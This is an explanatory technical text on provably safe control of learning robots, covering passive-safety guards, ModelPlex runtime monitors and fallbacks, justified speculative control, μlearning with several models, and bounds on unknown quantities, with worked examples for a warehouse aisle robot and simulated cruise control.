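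The guards described so far assume maximum acceleration, even when the robot selects light braking. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a guard that uses the acceleration the robot actually selects. This guard handles light braking as a separate case, which the later guards of Hunt and colleagues and Feng and colleagues do not.

### A parked robot and a running person

Suppose the robot has stopped in a doorway and a person looking at a phone walks into it. Passive safety holds because the robot was not moving. Passive friendly safety also holds if the robot left enough room for the person to stop. Static safety does not apply because its proof assumes that obstacles never move. The person may still be injured, and none of the proofs covers injuries. Mitsch and colleagues consider a robot safe if it can never be at fault for a collision. The formula defines fault in advance, but a warehouse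 operator or a court might judge the same event differently.

If an obstacle exceeds its assumed top speed, the guarantee no longer holds, even while the robot is moving. Suppose the gap is just over 5.31 m, so the robot accelerates for half a second, but the person is running towards it at 3 m/s instead of the assumed 1.5 m/s. The robot brakes fully at its next decision, but they collide about a second after it began to accelerate, while it is still moving at 1.4 m/s. The theorem remains true because it covers only people who keep to the speed limit.

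Raising the limit to 3 m/s would prevent this, but accelerating would then require 7.94 m. Mitsch and colleagues suggest that the limit can also come from statistics, such as the range within two standard deviations of the average speed. The guarantee then becomes a probability of safety. If walking speeds follow a normal distribution, about one person in 44 is faster than the upper end of that range, and a group of a hundred independent passers-by has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one such person. Most people who exceed the limit will not be heading for the robot, but the proof no longer excludes a collision with those who are.

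### Someone behind a corner

Passive orientation safety does not cover a worker who steps out from behind a shelf, because the model assumes that nothing blocks the robot's view. The field of view has a limited angle but unlimited range. With a 90-degree field of view, our robot may accelerate only along arcs with a radius of more than 1.71 m. A nearly straight path always meets this condition because its radius is so large, however many shelves there are.

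The worker steps out after the robot has chosen its path, and the robot brakes at its next decision. If it hits her while braking, the postcondition is still true because she was hidden when the robot chose its path. Mitsch and colleagues intend this notion for structured spaces such as roads with lanes, where others can tell what a vehicle can see and can keep out of its way, unlike a warehouse with blind corners.

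An engineer can get passive safety back by assuming that a person might step out from each shelf end at 1.5 m/s. But the robot then has to slow down a great deal, to below 0.19 m/s, to coast past a shelf end at a distance of 1 m. If it made decisions twenty times a second instead of twice, it could pass at 0.90 m/s.

### Errors in position, speed and braking

Real robots know their position and speed only approximately, and their brakes do not always deliver what the computer requests. Mitsch and colleagues include each error as an interval with a fixed limit, and prove passive safety for every value within it:

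- **Position.** The measured position may be wrong by up to a given distance, which the guard adds to the required gap.
- **Speed.** The measured speed may be wrong by up to a given amount. The guard uses the highest speed consistent with the measurement.
- **Actuators.** The motor and brakes may deliver only a fraction of the requested acceleration, and this fraction can change from one cycle to the next. The guard assumes full acceleration now and the weakest braking afterwards, as if the robot sped up on a dry floor and then reached a wet one.

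Reaction time is already in the guard as *T*, which includes sensor delays and computing time. For our robot, accelerating at 1 m/s² under passive safety, changing one quantity at a time gives these figures:

| Change | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 m |
| Position error of up to 0.1 m | 5.41 m |
| Speed error of up to 0.1 m/s | 5.57 m |
| Braking as low as 75 percent of the request | 6.46 m |
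| Decisions every 0.25 s instead of 0.5 s | 3.86 m |

Halving the reaction time reduces the distance the robot needs by more than any of these errors adds. The dynamic window algorithm, a widely used method from 1997 that inspired the models, left reaction time out of its test for safe speeds. With a stationary obstacle 2 m away, that test would let our robot travel at 2.83 m/s, because the robot could stop in 2 m if it braked at once. The proved guard lets it coast only at speeds below 2 m/s.

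Each of the three errors has its own theorem, which extends the basic passive model. A robot subject to all three errors needs a further proof that combines them. Errors in an obstacle's position are simpler to handle, since the engineer can treat the obstacle as larger than it is, but this does not help when a camera misses a person.

### Avoiding harm and reaching the goal

A robot that never moves satisfies all four definitions if it starts with enough room around it. Proofs about reaching a goal, called liveness proofs, therefore need a different kind of formula. In dL, such a formula can use angle brackets, which mean "there is a run", to express that the robot is able to arrive.

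The simplest theorem concerns a straight lane with no obstacles. At least one run takes the robot into a goal region, and no run takes it out at the far end, provided the region is wide enough for the robot's approach speed. At 0.5 m/s, our robot covers 0.25 m in one cycle and needs another 0.06 m to brake, so the region must be more than 0.31 m wide.

Another theorem covers an intersection where an obstacle crosses the robot's path. Mitsch and colleagues assume that the obstacle has a minimum speed above zero as well as a top speed, because otherwise it could stop in the middle and block the way forever. In the proof, the robot lets the obstacle pass and then accelerates. A worker who stops at the crossing to read a label violates the minimum-speed assumption, so the robot may wait as long as she stands there. The problem is worse in an open space, because a moving obstacle could block each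 new path as soon as the robot selects it.

These results matter less for a learner than they may seem to, because "there is a run" means only that some sequence of permitted actions reaches the goal, and the learner still has to find it. In the intersection theorem, the run also includes the obstacle's choices, so the formula by itself means only that the robot and the obstacle can get past each other, not that the robot will get past whatever the obstacle does.

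Stronger theorems guarantee that every run reaches the goal by a deadline, but they require a controller with fewer options, one that brakes only when necessary. This leaves less for a learner to decide. If the goal region begins 10 m away and the approach speed is 0.5 m/s, our robot provably arrives and stops within any deadline longer than 21.25 seconds.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

In a crowd, the guard may never let the robot move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Frozone* (2020) describes robots that halt or oscillate indefinitely among pedestrians. According to *L2B* (2020), this happens once congestion passes a certain level and the planner finds every forward path unsafe. Some planners take long detours instead.

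Under the passive guard, a robot at rest can begin to move only if everyone is farther away than *TV*, the distance a person can cover before the robot's next decision. For our robot this is 0.75 m, so a square 1.5 m wide around it has to be empty. If people stood at random with an average of one per square metre, the square would be empty about one time in ten. At two per square metre, the upper end of the densities *Frozone* considers, that falls to about one time in ninety. Even then the robot could only move very slowly. Mitsch and colleagues found that one of their robots has a maximum safe speed of zero when obstacles that move at 2 m/s are 0.25 m away, a distance they use to represent a doorway.

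More frequent decisions help here too. If our robot made a decision every 0.05 seconds, it could coast at up to 0.46 m/s with the nearest person half a metre away. It would still have to allow for everyone around it turning and walking straight at it, which people in a crowd rarely do.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports earlier arguments that even perfect predictions of where each person will go are not enough to get a robot through a crowd if it ignores cooperation. People make room for one another, and a robot that treats their paths as fixed may find no gap, although one would open if it moved forward. A proof could assume such cooperation, and the robot would then need less space. But the guarantee would no longer cover someone who fails to step aside, such as a person looking at a phone.

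*Frozone* does not assume that pedestrians will cooperate. It predicts which pedestrians might trap the robot and steers around that area early, to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre. A learner confined by a passive guard could similarly learn to avoid places where the guard would delay it. It is hard to tell how well such methods cope with denser crowds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds report neither controlled densities nor tests at densities beyond those used in development.

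## How monitors confine a learning robot to proved actions

A guard protects a robot only if a program evaluates it before every action, and the proof behind the guard applies only while the robot moves as the model predicts. Both conditions require tests that run on the robot's own computer. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such tests from a proved model and proves them correct.

### What to check while the robot is moving

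In *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, Platzer asks which of the four parts of the safety claim `init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe` a running system can check. The starting condition *init* is easy to check if sensors can measure it, and a robot that fails the check should stay switched off. Checking *safe* is pointless because the robot is already unsafe when the check fails. For *ctrl*, the computer can test each decision before it reaches the motor and override a bad one. For *plant*, it can only compare the observed motion with the predicted motion and take the best remaining action when they differ.

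A monitor has to check each action before the robot carries it out, because checking the loop invariant in every cycle can reveal the danger too late. Suppose the aisle robot is moving at 2 m/s, is 2.3 m from the wall and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 1.0 m to stop, so the invariant `v²/(2B) ≤ d` holds. If it now accelerates at 1 m/s² for half a second, it ends up 1.18 m from the wall at 2.5 m/s and needs 1.56 m to stop. The check fails only then, when the robot will hit the wall at about 1.2 m/s even with full braking. Mitsch and Platzer add that the invariant describes only what the model preserves, so checking it does not reveal whether the real robot behaves like the model.

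### From a proved model to an arithmetic test

ModelPlex starts with two states, one before a control cycle and one after it. If the model has a run that leads from one to the other, the safety proof covers what happened. In dL, this condition is a formula with angle brackets:

`⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺)`

Here *p*, *v* and *a* are the position, speed and acceleration before the cycle, and a raised plus marks their values after it. The formula is true exactly when some run of the model produces the later values from the earlier ones. A robot's computer can't evaluate it quickly, because it contains a loop, choices and differential equations. KeYmaera X therefore uses the rules of dL to reduce the formula to plain arithmetic in advance.

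Fulton and Platzer illustrate the result with the car from the first safety proof above, which either accelerates at a rate *A* or coasts:

`((a := A ∪ a := 0); {p′ = v, v′ = a})*`

The reduction takes four steps for this car:

1. Replace the loop with a single pass. A single pass is also a run of the loop, so this can only make the test stricter.
2. Split the choice into two formulas joined by "or", one for accelerating and one for coasting.
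3. Replace the differential equation with its solution. After accelerating for a time *t*, the car is at `p + vt + At²/2` and moves at `v + At`.
4. Replace the unknown duration *t* with the measured duration *t*⁺.

The result is the model monitor, which tests whether the model allows the last observed change of state:

`(t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ a⁺ = A ∧ v⁺ = v + At⁺ ∧ p⁺ = p + vt⁺ + A(t⁺)²/2)`
`∨ (t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ a⁺ = 0 ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p + vt⁺)`

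Each step replaces a formula with one that is equivalent to it or implies it, so the final arithmetic test implies the original formula. If the measured values pass this test, the model therefore has a run that matches them. But if any step made the test stricter, the monitor may reject a change that the model allows.

The controller monitor tests only the decision. A differential equation may run for zero time, so ModelPlex can leave the motion out:

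`(a⁺ = A ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p) ∨ (a⁺ = 0 ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p)`

The car's program may set the acceleration to *A* or to zero, but may not change the position or speed. It has no guard because the only claim about this car is that it never rolls backwards. For the aisle robot, the accelerating branch would also contain the guard.

Suppose a car moving at 2 m/s is commanded to accelerate at 1 m/s² for half a second. The controller monitor correctly accepts the action beforehand because accelerating is permitted. The model predicts that the car will reach 2.5 m/s and travel 1.125 m. If the wheels slip and the sensors measure 2.3 m/s and 1.075 m, the model monitor rejects the transition.

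The model check should account for the time between position readings. Platzer's talk *Safe AI for CPS* sketches the check as a program that reads the position, acts, reads the position again, and tests whether the model would reach the new position at some time *t*. This test is weak for a coasting car. A car at 2 m/s that appears to have jumped ten metres ahead passes, because five seconds of coasting would explain the change. A model with a clock and a limit of *T* seconds per cycle rules out this explanation if *T* is less than five.

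### What the monitors prove and what they cost

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a state satisfying *init* and every pair of consecutive observations passes the model monitor, then every observed state is safe. The proof is by induction. Each accepted pair corresponds to a run of the model, and joining these runs end to end gives a longer run of the model, which the safety theorem covers. The same argument shows that the loop invariant holds in every observed state.

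The theorem about controller monitors relies on this. If the invariant holds and the monitor accepts the action, the invariant still holds after the decision, and the modelled physics can continue from the resulting state.

A program can produce the monitors automatically if the model has no nested loops and its differential equations have simple solutions. In 2015, a prototype took 23 seconds to derive the controller monitor for the ground robot of Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer. The monitor contains 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. The slow reasoning is finished before the robot moves, and evaluating the monitor takes time proportional to its length. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so Mitsch and Platzer calculate with intervals that contain the true values. Rounding can then make the monitor stricter but never more lenient.

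It is easy to make a mistake when writing such a test by hand. For example, the instruction `t := 0` in a model suggests the condition `t⁺ = 0`, which is wrong because the clock keeps running during the movement. A correct formula must then be turned into a correct program, and *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) covers that step with proofs too.

Sensor noise causes more trouble in practice. An equation such as `v⁺ = v + At⁺` almost never holds exactly for measured values, so the monitor above would reject nearly every transition of a real car. The remedy is to include the noise in the model, as with the errors in position, speed and braking described earlier. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, add a disturbance with fixed limits to the car's acceleration.

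For the aisle robot, suppose the disturbance is at most 0.2 m/s² in either direction. After half a second of full braking from 2 m/s, the model allows any speed from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s, so the monitor accepts any speed in that range. But the guard has to allow for the same disturbance, which makes it stricter. To accelerate at 1 m/s², the robot now needs a gap of 3.03 m instead of 2.69 m.

Fulton and Platzer reject leaving out rare disturbances to save space, because a disturbance with a 5 percent probability may still occur during a long drive.

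### Monitor, shield and fallback action

A monitor only accepts or rejects actions. The shield responds to a rejection by blocking or replacing the action. The replacement, such as full braking, is called the fallback action. In ModelPlex, the shield replaces a rejected action with one that the safety proof covers. Feng and colleagues use the same arrangement for their trains, where the shield overrides acceleration when the distance is too short.

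A shield can also act earlier, by removing forbidden actions before the learner chooses. This is as safe as replacing a forbidden action after the learner proposes it, but it can lead to different behaviour. When our robot may coast but not accelerate, a learner offered only the permitted actions may choose to coast. If the learner instead proposes to accelerate and the shield substitutes full braking, the robot slows down more than the guard requires.

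ModelPlex resembles an older design called Simplex, in which a reliable controller takes over from an experimental one. Mitsch and Platzer's main addition is to check the physics as well as the controller. However, the fallback is less well justified after a failed model check than after a rejected action, because full braking preserves the invariant in the model, and the observations have just shown that the model is wrong.

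Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which tests whether an action will preserve the invariant for another cycle if the physics deviates from the model by up to a known amount. Suppose our robot is about to coast at 2 m/s with a gap of 2.3 m. The controller monitor accepts this, since coasting needs only 2.0 m. But if an unmodelled slope could speed the robot up by 0.5 m/s², it might cover 1.06 m in the cycle and then need another 1.27 m to stop. The total of 2.33 m exceeds the gap, so the prediction monitor rejects coasting and the robot brakes.

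This protects the robot for one cycle. If the slope continues, even full braking may fail to preserve the invariant in later cycles, so the model should include any lasting disturbance. Mitsch and Platzer say no guarantee is possible if the physics can deviate without limit.

In one example, the monitors are used in a simulated water tank, where the aim is to keep the level from exceeding 1. The controller runs every two seconds. At 4 seconds it requests too much inflow, the controller monitor rejects the request, and the fallback drains the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unexpected disturbance adds 0.05 to the rate at which the level rises. The controller monitor detects nothing, because the controller's commands are acceptable. The model monitor detects the deviation at 14 seconds, after the disturbance has raised the level by an extra 0.1. The fallback then prevents an overflow, but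 only because the disturbance was small.

### Justified speculative control

In justified speculative control, Fulton and Platzer combine the two monitors with a learner. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The program observes the current state and applies the model monitor to the last transition. In the first cycle there is no such transition, and the test counts as passed.
2. If the last transition passes, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts in the current state.
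3. If it fails, the learner chooses among all actions.
4. The robot carries out the chosen action. The program observes the new state and the reward, and updates what the learner has learned.

The third step is the speculation, which Fulton and Platzer consider justified because the model has just made a wrong prediction. The algorithm requires at least one permitted action in every state but otherwise works with any learner, including one that uses a Q-table or a neural network. The printed pseudocode never updates the stored action that the model monitor is supposed to check, so implementers should follow the paper's formal definition instead.

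The guarantee applies to an accurately modelled environment. Write *u*(*s*) for the state immediately after the program selects action *u* in state *s*, and *E*(*s*, *u*) for the state the robot reaches at the end of the cycle. Double brackets around a program stand for the set of all pairs of states that its runs connect. The environment is accurately modelled if, for every state *s* and action *u*,

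`(s, u(s)) ∈ ⟦ctrl⟧ implies (u(s), E(s, u)) ∈ ⟦plant⟧`

In words, whenever the controller model permits an action, the actual result is one that the modelled physics allows. Actions that the controller model forbids may have any effect.

Theorem 1 states that if the dL safety formula is valid and the environment is accurately modelled, every state the learner reaches is safe.

The proof uses the loop invariant *J*. The learner starts in a state satisfying *init*, so *J* holds there. Suppose that *J* holds in the current state and the last transition passed the model monitor. The learner can then choose only an action that the controller monitor accepts, so the decision is a run of *ctrl*. Because the model of the environment is accurate, the motion that follows is a run of *plant*. Together they form one run of `ctrl; plant`, and the proof in KeYmaera X established that every such run preserves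 *J*. So *J* holds in the next state, and *J* implies *safe*. The model allows the new transition, so it passes the model monitor, and the argument repeats for the next cycle.

The last step of the induction requires the monitor to accept every transition the model allows. In general, ModelPlex guarantees only the converse, that the model allows every transition the monitor accepts. In the original design of Mitsch and Platzer, a false alarm causes only some unnecessary braking, but in justified speculative control it removes all restrictions on the learner. The monitor of the simple car is exact, so false alarms cannot occur with perfect measurements. With noisy sensors and no tolerance in the model, the same monitor would raise a false alarm in almost every cycle, and the learner would be unrestricted almost all the time.

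The theorem also doesn't show that speculation is safe, because it applies only to accurately modelled environments. In such an environment, with an exact monitor, every transition passes and the robot never speculates.

### Cruise control without crashes

Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm with Q-learning on a simulated car that follows another. The state consists of the gap between the cars and their relative speed, which is positive when they are moving apart. The follower can always choose a relative acceleration of *A*, which tends to open the gap. It can choose −*B*, which tends to close the gap, if a guard shows that it could still avoid a collision after *T* seconds. It can also keep the gap constant if the relative speed is zero.

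The guard has the same structure as the aisle robot's, with *A* in the role of braking. The printed model lacks an instruction to reset its clock in each cycle. This makes the safety formula false, because the clock could start at a large negative value and let the first movement last much longer than *T*.

After training, Fulton and Platzer ran each learned policy from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable. There were 12,848 of these. They counted how often the follower crashed, how often it fell behind and lost the leader, and how often it held a steady distance:

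| Training steps | Learner | Crash | Fall behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Monitored | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Plain Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | Monitored | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Plain Q-learning | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | Monitored | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Plain Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitored learner also never entered an unsafe state during training. This is consistent with the theorem but is little evidence of learning, because a learner that picked permitted actions at random would not have crashed either.

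In Fulton and Platzer's table, after 1,000 training steps, the monitored policy crashed from 10,644 fewer starting states than the unmonitored one, fell behind the car in front from 10,397 more, and held steady from 247 more. The paper's text wrongly says that the monitored policy fell behind from significantly fewer states. The monitors mostly turned crashes into failures to follow. That is a large gain in safety, but a cruise control that loses the car in front from 98 percent of its starting states is not very useful. A hundred times more training raised the share of steady runs only from 2.2 to 3.7 percent.

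The monitored learner does better on the steady counts by a factor of three to seven, and Fulton and Platzer take this as a sign that monitors make learning more efficient. But the baseline is weak, since plain Q-learning still crashed from more than 80 percent of the starting states after 100,000 steps. With three actions in each of at least 12,848 states, its table has more than 38,000 entries. If a training step is a single decision, a thousand steps can correct at most a thousand of them.

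The same shortage of training may explain much of why the car falls behind its leader. The finished policy must also act in states the learner never visited, and the guarantee covers it only if there is a known safe fallback for those states. The obvious fallback here is to widen the gap, and a car that keeps doing that loses its leader. Fulton and Platzer describe their experiments as preliminary.

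### Errors that the model does not contain

In a second experiment, the simulator had a 5 percent chance of reducing the gap by two units, which the model does not allow, so the theorem no longer applied. The monitored policies crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, respectively. The plain policies crashed from more than 10,500 in each case. Fulton and Platzer attribute all the monitored policies' crashes to the injected errors.

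These are good results for a learner without a guarantee, but some of this robustness probably comes from the same excessive caution. The monitored policies again fell behind from more than 96 percent of the starting states, and a car that keeps widening the gap soon has room to lose two units.

In a third experiment, Fulton and Platzer tried to make better use of the periods of speculation by also changing the reward when the model monitor's test fails. The reward is then higher the closer the observed state is to one the model predicts, which should steer the learner back to situations the model describes. To compute this reward, they convert the monitor's yes-or-no test into a number that measures the discrepancy.

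| Error rate | Crashing starts, original algorithm | Crashing starts, steering back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The differences are small. If the crashes are independent random events, chance would typically produce a difference of about nine between two counts of this size, so 41 against 34 is weak evidence of an improvement. The slides of a talk by Fulton and Platzer list 24 crashes instead of 34 for the variant at 50 percent, which would be stronger evidence, but at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

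The new reward can also lead the robot into danger, because a state that the model predicts well may still be dangerous. Suppose the aisle robot rolls onto a wet patch that weakens its brakes but does not affect coasting. Its speed then differs from the prediction when it brakes but matches it perfectly when it coasts, so a learner rewarded only for reducing the discrepancy would coast towards the wall.

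### Removing the restrictions when the model fails

The main objection to justified speculative control is that it lets the learner take any action exactly when the robot may be in danger. The switch also comes late, since the model monitor can detect a failure only after it has affected the robot's motion.

Suppose our robot is 1.5 m from the wall at 2 m/s when it reaches the wet patch, where its brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. The guard rules out coasting and accelerating, so the robot brakes fully. Half a second later it is 0.69 m from the wall and moving at 1.25 m/s. The model predicted 1 m/s, so the model monitor's check fails. If the robot keeps braking, it will stop 17 cm short of the wall. Under justified speculative control, however, the learner may now choose any action. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², the robot hits the wall at 1.7 m/s before the next decision.

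Fulton and Platzer remove the restrictions because the model that determined which actions were permitted has turned out to be wrong. Their slides show a car approaching an obstacle, where an action that is safe in the model leads to a crash in reality. Full braking would be such an action if the aisle robot could steer and its brakes failed completely. A fixed fallback would take the robot straight into the wall, while an unrestricted learner could swerve.

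But a learner that is free to swerve may not do so the first time the brakes fail, because it learns by trying and has no experience of that failure. Speculation does little harm in a simulator, where the learner can crash until it finds out what works, but on a real robot even the first mistake can do damage. Full braking is often still reasonable when the model is somewhat wrong, as on the wet patch, and an engineer can judge in advance which failures would make it harmful.

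Fulton and Platzer did not compare speculation with a fixed fallback, so their experiments do not show which approach is better. The robot also had little opportunity to speculate. With an error rate of 5 percent per step, the next transition passes the monitor 95 percent of the time, so the restrictions usually return after a single free choice.

After a transition violates the model, a return to transitions that match it does not restore the guarantee. The induction can restart only from a state where the invariant holds, and the model monitor checks only the last transition. A sudden loss of two units of distance may leave the follower without enough room to avoid the car in front. The next transition can then match the model perfectly, and the learner can go back to choosing permitted actions, but none of them will prevent the crash. A program can address part of this problem by checking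 the invariant itself after every model failure. If the invariant holds and the model is accurate from then on, the proof applies again.

In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe their treatment of model failures as a best-effort attempt and note that no guarantee holds unless deviations from the model are limited. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses several models instead of one, so the failure of one model no longer has to remove every restriction.

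## Exploring when the model is incomplete or partly unknown

An engineer often knows only roughly how a robot will behave. Its brakes may be new or worn, and the floor may slope by an unknown amount. A model that assumes the worst keeps the robot safe but slow, while an overly optimistic model gives no guarantee. In 2019, Fulton and Platzer proposed giving the robot several proved models and letting it rule out the wrong ones as it operates. The method that Feng and colleagues presented in October 2025 at OOPSLA, a programming-languages conference, uses a single model with unknown quantities that the robot measures. In both methods, the robot is cautious at first and gets more freedom as it collects observations.

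### Acting on several models at once

Suppose the aisle robot has one of three kinds of brakes, which deliver exactly 2, 1.5 or 1 m/s², and nobody knows which. The engineer writes a model for each kind, proves it safe and derives its controller monitor and model monitor. Fulton and Platzer call the algorithm that uses these models μlearning, short for model update learning. Each cycle has four steps:

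1. The program checks the last transition against every model still in the set and discards each model whose model monitor rejects it.
2. It collects the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining models accept.
3. The learner chooses one of these actions.
4. The robot carries it out, and the learner updates its policy from the new state and the reward.

Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s, is 2.1 m from the wall and decides every half second. Coasting needs a gap of 2.0 m with the strongest brakes, 2.33 m with the middle ones and 3.0 m with the weakest. The gap is too small under two of the three models, so the robot may not coast and brakes fully instead. The models predict speeds of 1, 1.25 and 1.5 m/s after half a second. If the sensors measure 1.25 m/s, only the middle model remains possible.

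The robot is now 1.29 m from the wall. Coasting for another cycle needs 1.15 m if the robot has the middle brakes and 1.41 m if it has the weakest. The learner may coast only because the weakest brakes have been ruled out.

### Changing a model and its proof together

Producing the candidate models and proving each one from scratch would take a lot of expert time. Fulton and Platzer reduce this work with verification-preserving model updates, which take a dL formula and the script that proves it, and produce a new formula with its own proof script. KeYmaera X can check the new proof like any other, so a mistake in the update cannot lead to a false theorem.

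The differential equations in a model are assumptions about the world, so an update may change them to account for new data or a suspected error. The guards follow from the equations and the safety condition, so changing the equations means deriving the guards again. For example, one update adds a disturbance with fixed limits to the equations, then adjusts the guards and the proof.

Other updates in the library replace a symbol such as *B* with a measured value, or replace a crude worst-case limit with a closer approximation. Another turns a fixed obstacle into one that moves in a circle, so that the robot has to stay clear of the entire circle. (The equations printed for this example, `x′ = −y, y′ = −x`, have a sign error and describe a hyperbola.)

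The most ambitious update needs no initial model. It searches for linear differential equations that fit recorded runs, then computes a controller and a safety proof for them. The proof assumes that the learned equations are right. The recorded runs cannot guarantee this, because other equations may also fit them but predict different behavior in situations the robot has not yet met.

### A correct model must be in the set

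Fulton and Platzer prove that if one of the initial models is accurate, every state the learner reaches is safe. "Accurate" means the same here as in justified speculative control.

The proof works by tracking the accurate model through the run. While this model is in the set, the learner can choose only actions that the model's controller monitor accepts. The resulting transition is a run of the accurate model, so it preserves that model's invariant. The model monitor accepts the transition, so the accurate model stays in the set for the next cycle. The wrong models can only remove actions from the learner's choices, so they cannot make the robot less safe.

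The printed proof assumes at each step only that the current state is safe. That is too weak for a robot with momentum, which may be safe now but already too close to the wall to stop. The proof works if it instead assumes the accurate model's loop invariant at each step and shows that the invariant still holds afterwards. The robot must then also start in a state that satisfies this model's initial condition. Since nobody knows which model is accurate, the engineer has to check the initial conditions of all of them.

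The assumption that the set contains an accurate model is demanding. If the brakes deliver 1.7 m/s², the robot slows to 1.15 m/s in half a second, which matches none of the three models, and the program discards them all. In the printed algorithm, the learner may then choose any action, because no models remain to rule any out. A practical version would need a fallback action for this case. The engineer can make an empty set less likely by giving each model a range of braking strengths, though this makes the guards stricter.

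Sensor noise can also make a model monitor reject the accurate model. In justified speculative control, such a false alarm usually removes the restrictions for one cycle, but in μlearning it permanently deletes the accurate model. If some wrong models remain, the robot keeps following their restrictions, and there may be no sign that the guarantee has been lost.

The method also requires every state to have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models. The three brake models meet this condition because full braking is the fallback in each. But suppose that in one model a forklift may hit the robot from behind unless the robot keeps moving, and in another the robot must stop for an obstacle ahead. Each model allows a safe action, but there may be no action that is safe under both. Adding models makes it more likely that one of them is right, but it also leaves the learner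 with fewer actions.

### Choosing actions that tell the models apart

Coasting gives no information about the brakes, since all three models predict the same motion. Briefly applying the brakes distinguishes the models. Fulton and Platzer therefore add a version of the algorithm that looks for such experiments. It uses the models to predict the result of each permitted action and, with a fixed probability called the elimination rate, chooses an action that will rule out at least one model.

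The wrong models provably disappear eventually, with probability 1, if in every state the robot has, for each wrong model, an action that is safe under all models and would refute that one. With nine wrong models and an elimination rate of one half, this takes at most 18 steps on average. But the condition is hard to meet in every state. The aisle robot cannot test its brakes while it is standing still, and if it has stopped close to the wall, the guards may prevent it from moving.

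Without this condition, a badly chosen experiment can leave the robot permanently unable to identify the correct model. Fulton and Platzer give an example in which a controller may set a quantity *x* to 0 or 1, but only once, at the start. After that, *x* changes at an unknown rate, which three models give as 0, 5 or *x* itself. The models predict different values almost immediately if *x* starts at 1. If it starts at 0, *x* stays there whether the rate is 0 or *x*, so the experiment can only settle whether the rate is 5. An algorithm that only requires an experiment to eliminate one model may choose 0 and never determine which of the other two is correct.

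The main experiment again simulated cruise control. An unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. It stayed constant within each episode, or training run, but changed between episodes. Over 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps each, μlearning had no crashes, compared with 204 for justified speculative control, and collected more reward.

This comparison favours μlearning because its models included the error that the simulator introduced. It shows the benefit of anticipating an error, but not how either method performs when nobody anticipated the error. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors into Python by hand and simulated the motion in discrete steps, so the proofs do not cover the exact program they ran.

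In a further simulation, a car crosses an intersection and then meets a pedestrian who may stay on the pavement or step into the road. After each part of the journey, the program restores the full set of models, because ruling out a model of the other car gives no information about the pedestrian. Every state in which one part can end must also be a safe starting state for the next. The paper gives no crash figures for this simulation.

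### Unknown quantities with known bounds

A finite list of models can't easily cover a quantity that can take any value, especially one that varies from place to place, such as the acceleration *f*(*x*) due to an unknown slope. Feng and colleagues leave *f* in the model as an unknown symbol and prove safety for every function that meets the stated assumptions. In this example, the assumptions are that *f* never exceeds a limit *F* and changes by at most *k* per metre.

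Because the robot does not know *f*, its guard uses an upper bound on *f*(*x*), initially *F*. When a sensor reading justifies a smaller upper bound, the program puts it into the guard, and the robot may drive closer to the wall or accelerate for longer. The original proof still applies, provided the new bound is true.

A bound on the slope is valid only at the robot's current position. It has to rise by *k* for every metre the robot travels, so old information gradually becomes useless. The model represents this by letting the bound grow at the rate *kv*. A bound on a quantity that does not depend on position, such as a constant error in the motor, stays valid wherever the robot goes.

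The engineer must prove four statements about the model. The first three are the usual ones, but they now assume that the bounds are true: the invariant implies safety, every cycle preserves the invariant, and the controller always permits at least one action. The fourth is that tightening a bound never makes a state violate the invariant.

Each rule for calculating a bound needs its own proof as well. For the slope, suppose the robot took a reading ωᵢ at position xᵢ, and the reading was too low by an unknown error ηᵢ. The engineer has to prove that

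`f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ`

This follows directly from the limit on how fast *f* can change. It holds for any error, so the theorem prover does not have to handle probability. The running program does that when it replaces the unknown error with a margin.

### How large the margin has to be

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The program chooses ε, the allowed probability that the new bound is wrong. For one reading taken at the robot's current position, it adds a margin of σ*z*, where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. If ε is one in a million and σ is 0.1 m/s², *z* is about 4.75 and the margin is about 0.48 m/s².

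Averaging several readings reduces it. If the inequality above holds for each reading, it also holds for their weighted average, with weights λᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1. Independent errors partly cancel, and their weighted average has a standard deviation of `σ√(Σλᵢ²)`. With probability at least 1 − ε, therefore,

`f(x) ≤ Σλᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + σz√(Σλᵢ²)`

With 25 equal weights, the square root is 1/5 and the margin for noise falls to about 0.10 m/s². But some of the readings come from farther away, which makes the term with *k* larger. Suppose the robot takes one reading per metre, the latest at its current position. The total margin above the average reading is then as follows, in m/s²:

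| Readings used | *k* = 0.004 per metre | *k* = 0.04 per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Latest 5 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Latest 25 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

Using 25 readings is better than using five on a floor whose slope changes slowly, but worse than using one where the slope can change ten times as fast.

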